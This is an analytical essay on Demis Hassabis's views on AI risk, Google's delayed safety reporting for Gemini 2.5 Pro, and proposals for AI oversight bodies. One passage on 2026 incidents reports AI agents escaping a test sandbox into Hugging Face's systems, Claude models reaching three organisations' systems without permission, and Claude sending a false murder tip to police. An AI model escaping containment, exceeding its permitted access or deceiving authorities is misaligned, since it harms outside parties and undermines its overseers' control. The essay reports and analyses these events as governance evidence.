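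At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks and to disclose what part, if any, outside bodies such as government safety institutes played in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days later and added detailed results on 28 April, according to TIME. Those results showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

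On 29 August the activist group PauseAI UK published its letter to Hassabis, signed by 60 British parliamentarians (later 63). They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to commit to a timetable for future safety reports, to name its outside testers and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. The last request was a response to Google's explanation in April that the release had been "experimental". By then, Google had offered the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

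A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google then told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Meta and OpenAI had also drawn criticism or cut back on safety disclosures that year. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind was nearby.

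The wording of the commitments gives Google a partial defence. As PauseAI UK quoted them, they called for independent testers "as appropriate", and the request for a timetable suggests that there was no clear deadline for reports. Google also said it had run its own safety tests before the release, and the published results were not alarming. But releasing a model to the public and explaining its risks a month later hardly fits the spirit of a transparency promise. It is also what we would expect if Hassabis is right about racing. Waiting for the full results would have delayed the release by about five weeks at most, and probably less if Google had already done the tests.

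There is still a good case for staying in the race. Hassabis told Fridman that people who believe in AGI mostly want to be at the frontier so that they can influence how it develops and "steward that technology safely into the world". If other companies will build AGI anyway, a careful laboratory that drops out does little to change when it arrives and leaves the decisions to less careful people. It also loses access to the most capable models, which safety researchers most need to study, and governments have less reason to listen to it.

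This argument depends on the laboratory being more careful than its rivals even when care puts it at a disadvantage. Almost any company can claim that, so the test is whether it delays a release, gives up a contract or publishes results that embarrass it. The argument would also be weaker if the laboratory's own progress made others hurry, since it would then be helping to cause the race it was trying to moderate. On this evidence, Google did not do especially well in 2025. It kept pace with its competitors and, like them, reported late. That doesn't refute the case for staying, because the most important decisions may come closer to AGI, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust that the company will show restraint.

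### Attacks and accidents in 2026

In December 2025 Hassabis told Axios that attacks on energy and water systems were the "most obvious vulnerable vector" for catastrophic harm from AI. He thought they were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI.

Eight months later, in August 2026, American agencies described something close to this. The National Security Agency, the FBI and others warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated tools against industrial control equipment of a kind common in energy, water and farming (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The agencies called it "an active threat", but they described attackers scouting targets and developing tools, and treated disruption as a possible later step.

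The warnings broadened towards the end of the year. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or name the agencies targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

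Hassabis was right about the direction and the likely targets. But none of these warnings described the catastrophe he had in mind, such as a city losing its water supply. His prediction was not very bold, since hackers had attacked power and water systems long before they had AI.

At a summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, Hassabis called that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not improve, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Liu's *谷歌首席科学家警告* (2026) describes the incidents behind the remark. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped isolation during an internal security test and entered part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the real systems of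 three organisations without permission during similar tests. In October it also disclosed that Claude had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it.

These incidents are much closer to loss of control than to misuse, because nobody at either company wanted the models to act this way. They are mild examples, since the July cases happened in tests of hacking ability, where people had told the models to attack something, though not those targets, and the companies could still shut the models down. But in 2025 Hassabis had described loss of control as a danger on a different timescale from misuse, and small versions of both occurred in the same year. The OpenAI case is also directly relevant to his confidence in sandboxes, because the agents got out of one.

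Hassabis told Fry in December 2025 that if something went wrong, he hoped it would be "medium-sized" and serve as a warning to humanity. The 2026 incidents were smaller than that. In Dublin he said this was because the systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, and he urged the industry to learn from the safeguards that biologists and nuclear engineers use.

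## International standards and a CERN for AGI

Hassabis's case for international cooperation starts from how easily AI crosses borders. He told Perrigo in April 2025 that AI systems can spread around the world and affect almost everyone, wherever and however people build them. If one country forbids its companies to release a model that can help design a virus, a company in another country might still release one. People in the first country could then download the model, or catch a virus that someone abroad designed with it. Each country's safety therefore depends partly on other countries' rules.

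Governments are unlikely to fix this separately because racing gives each one a reason to keep its own rules weak. A shared standard removes that reason, as long as each government can tell whether the others are following it.

This shows that national rules are not enough, but not that every country has to agree. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and most of them are American or Chinese, so a deal between those two governments would cover most of the danger for a while. Hassabis wanted something broader. At SXSW London in June 2025, he noted that many countries were doing AI research or hosting data centres, according to ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025). Those countries' consent becomes more important over time, because abilities first limited to the best laboratories tend to appear later in open-weight models. A deal between two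 countries would probably only provide extra time, though that time would be very useful if AGI is five to ten years away.

Hassabis wanted the standards to cover how developers build AI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. A rule about deployment could require a model to pass certain tests before release, as many countries already do with medicines. A rule about goals would be much harder to enforce because nobody has a reliable way to check what goals a trained model has. *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025) described keeping models in line with human values as an unsolved scientific problem.

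Hassabis had no detailed plan for reaching agreement. In February he told Axios that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part, but he did not specify what they should agree to. In June he said that cooperation looked "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context", and asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could follow the technology. International rules are hard to adapt quickly because countries can take years to negotiate a treaty and years more to amend it, while AI companies release new models every few months. Governments could instead agree on an institution and let its experts update the rules, which may be why Hassabis's ideas were mostly about institutions.

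His comparison with climate policy weakens his case for cooperation more than he acknowledged. He told Perrigo that he didn't expect countries to act together quickly enough on climate change, and that he was counting on AI to help, "almost like the cavalry". But on his account, making AI safe requires the same kind of collective action, and there is no similar rescue to count on. His best reply is that the incentives are different. "It's in everyone's self-interest to make sure that goes well," he said in Perrigo's profile. Most of the harm from one country's emissions falls on other countries, whereas an AI system that escaped its developers' control would probably hurt their own country too. This is a good reason to hope for cooperation on loss of control, but a weaker reason to hope for it on misuse, since a government may want AI that can break into other countries' networks.

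### CERN, the IAEA and the United Nations

The most specific plan that journalists attributed to Hassabis in 2025 had three parts. In *AGI by 2035?*, Ibon (2025) wrote on 25 April that Hassabis was calling for an international research hub like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* added an umbrella organisation like the United Nations to oversee AGI's development. The details are uncertain because Ibon didn't say where or when Hassabis had proposed this and didn't quote him on it. The CERN part is much better supported. Hassabis described it himself in January 2026, and according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he had already suggested it in 2023, alongside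 a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

At CERN, near Geneva, a group of mostly European countries shares the cost of particle accelerators. The think tank Chatham House explained that pooling money and expertise let them do research on a scale none could have managed alone. Hassabis wanted the best researchers to work together in a similar way on the final steps to AGI.

The main argument for such a project is that it would stop the race when racing is most dangerous. If the leading researchers all worked in one place, nobody there would have to skip a test for fear that a competitor would release first. Safety researchers from many countries could also study the most advanced systems without needing a company's permission. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out an institutional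 blueprint.

But CERN has two advantages that an AGI project would lack. No company wanted to pay for the machine particle physicists needed, and their findings have almost no direct military or commercial use. AGI could be worth a fortune to whoever got it first. Companies can already pay for the research themselves, and a government that joined might give up a military lead. CERN also publishes its results, whereas a joint AGI project would have to keep many of them secret to prevent misuse, while employing people from countries that spy on each other. The project would also end the race only if everyone joined, because if one strong laboratory stayed outside, the members would have to hurry or let it win.

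Chatham House considered a more modest version, a body that coordinates international research on AI safety and has its own data centres. This avoids many of the problems, because a country gives up little by sharing something like a better way to detect deception in a model. But companies would still be racing to build AGI, which Hassabis wanted his version to prevent.

The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, compare them with each country's records, and install seals and cameras. This works fairly well because a bomb needs kilograms of material that is rare, radioactive and hard to make. The agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb.

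AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chip. Few companies make these chips, and a data centre with enough of them to train a frontier model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore count chips, but they would learn much less than they do from counting plutonium. The same chips can train a weather model or a system that finds security holes, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Finished models are even harder to track, because they are files, and no inspector can confirm that a country has deleted every copy. An IAEA for AI might work for the largest training runs, but it would have little control over what people did with the models afterwards.

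International nuclear oversight also took a long time to establish. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections came into force only in 1970. On Hassabis's 2025 forecast, governments would have to set up similar oversight for AI in well under half that time, without a comparable disaster to persuade them.

A body like the UN would presumably decide what AGI is for and who gets to use it, questions that inspectors and researchers have no authority to settle. At the UN, the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, and most General Assembly resolutions are not binding. A similar body for AI would give smaller countries a voice, but it would probably fail whenever the leading AI powers disagreed.

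Opponents of heavy regulation, such as Vance in Paris, reject such proposals. Others want rules but think one country has to go first. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, called regulation urgent and argued that Europe would have to follow the American lead. Hassabis's position in 2025 was somewhere in between. According to Perrigo's profile, he thought American export controls on AI chips, which aim to hold back China's AI industry, were "fine", but he wanted to avoid political choices that made the two countries antagonists. It is awkward to invite China into a shared project while supporting limits on the chips it would need to take part, but it isn't hopeless. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control while the Americans restricted technology exports.

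### A conditional pause

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said, and described his idea for an international CERN, where philosophers, social scientists and economists would work alongside the technologists. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

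The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes a piece for the Non Zero newsletter in which the journalist Robert Wright noted that AI safety advocates had applauded the answer. Wright was less impressed. He called it "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. He is right that the answer committed Hassabis to nothing, but it is still some evidence of what Hassabis wanted, because a laboratory head who thought that faster was simply better could have said no just as easily. Whatever he did to get the other companies to agree is better evidence.

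### The July 2026 proposal

Six months later, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

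The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share such models with the body up to 30 days before release. Its testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get round its guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Less capable models, for example from startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

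| | Ideas of 2025 | Essay of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Many countries together | The United States, with international standards to follow |
| Research | A joint project for the last steps to AGI | Companies go on building separately |
| Monitoring | An international agency like the IAEA | An industry-funded American body working with federal agencies |
| Decisions about use | A body like the UN | "Every part of society", with no institution named |
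| What the rules cover | Design, goals, deployment and use | Mainly tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release |
| Slowing down | No mechanism | A coordinated slowdown among frontier laboratories |

Hassabis's new plan keeps only one of the three institutions in a recognisable form, the monitor, and makes it American. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement at Davos that even the whole West acting alone would be no use. He presented the American body as a starting point for shared international standards, which makes sense as a second-best plan because the American government has authority over most of the leading companies, and foreign developers who want American customers would have to take the tests too. The new plan also suits Google much better, since an international project might have taken over its most valuable research, while a testing body would let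 it keep both the research and the profits. Google's interest is a reason to look closely at what Hassabis left out, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

The power to coordinate a slowdown is the part of the proposal that addresses racing most directly. A company willing to spend two more months on tests if its rivals did the same could find out whether they would. Rivals that make such a deal privately may break competition law, but a federally supervised body could give them a lawful way to make one. Hassabis didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A Chinese laboratory would have no obligation to slow down.

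The timing of the tests is another weakness. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, though any testing before release would have improved on Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the British AI Security Institute received only after its release. More importantly, a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems that same month escaped during an internal test, so a check just before release might have come too late. The essay encourages laboratories to maintain strong internal security, but only as good practice.

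Open-weight models are a problem for the plan because they cross borders, which is also why Hassabis wanted international rules. If a foreign company publishes a dangerous model, an American regulator can stop American businesses from deploying it, but criminals will still download it. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have grave hacking, biological and nuclear abilities, beyond any government's control (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). If so, the international half of the plan, which he described in less detail, is urgent too.

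### Reception and the call in Dublin

Before publishing the essay, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. He told Axios that the noises from the administration were "very positive" and that the other leaders agreed at a high level. This is his own account of private conversations, but the government and the labs both had a reason to want clearer rules. The month before, the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

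Amodei also wanted binding regulation, but from an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. The main difference is that an aviation-style regulator is part of the government, while a FINRA-style one is a private body under government supervision. A private body can probably pay higher salaries and change its rules faster, but a government agency is less likely to depend on the companies it regulates.

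Constantin (2026) noted in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that, under Hassabis's plan, the laboratories would fund the body that vets their models. Such a regulator may find it hard to be strict with them. Hassabis wanted industry funding because the body would need first-rate experts and a great deal of computing power. He told Axios that most of the board should be independent, with Turing Award winners and other experts on it. In the essay, he wanted the body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

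These are sensible protections, but the money matters less than whether a company can withhold it. American stockbrokers must belong to FINRA and pay its fees, so a broker who dislikes a ruling can't respond by leaving. Members of a voluntary AI body could leave and stop paying, and in its first phase the body would also be consulting them about the tests. It would be most vulnerable to pressure at the start, while setting standards that might later become law.

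ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raised a different objection, that it was unclear why rivals such as China would heed an American standards body. Access to American customers is one incentive, but it won't persuade a laboratory that sells mostly at home, or a government that suspects the tests are meant to protect American companies. China could more plausibly run similar tests under its own regulator, for its own reasons, and the two countries could then compare methods. That would fall well short of a shared authority, but it might achieve some of what Hassabis wanted.

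After Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August, he used the change to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October, he again called for an international body to set standards for developing AI and using it safely, ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reported. He wanted a certification process "proportionate with the risks" that could change quickly with the technology, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). This is close to the adaptable regulation he had asked for at SXSW sixteen months earlier, with certification as the mechanism.

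However, he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for similar restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian site Internetua. This is weak evidence about his views, since people sometimes decline to sign a letter because of a single sentence, and he had already published a longer proposal under his own name.

Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the American body running within months, ideally "before year-end". In early December 2026 there was still no sign of it, and Congress had not passed a law creating a comparable regulator.
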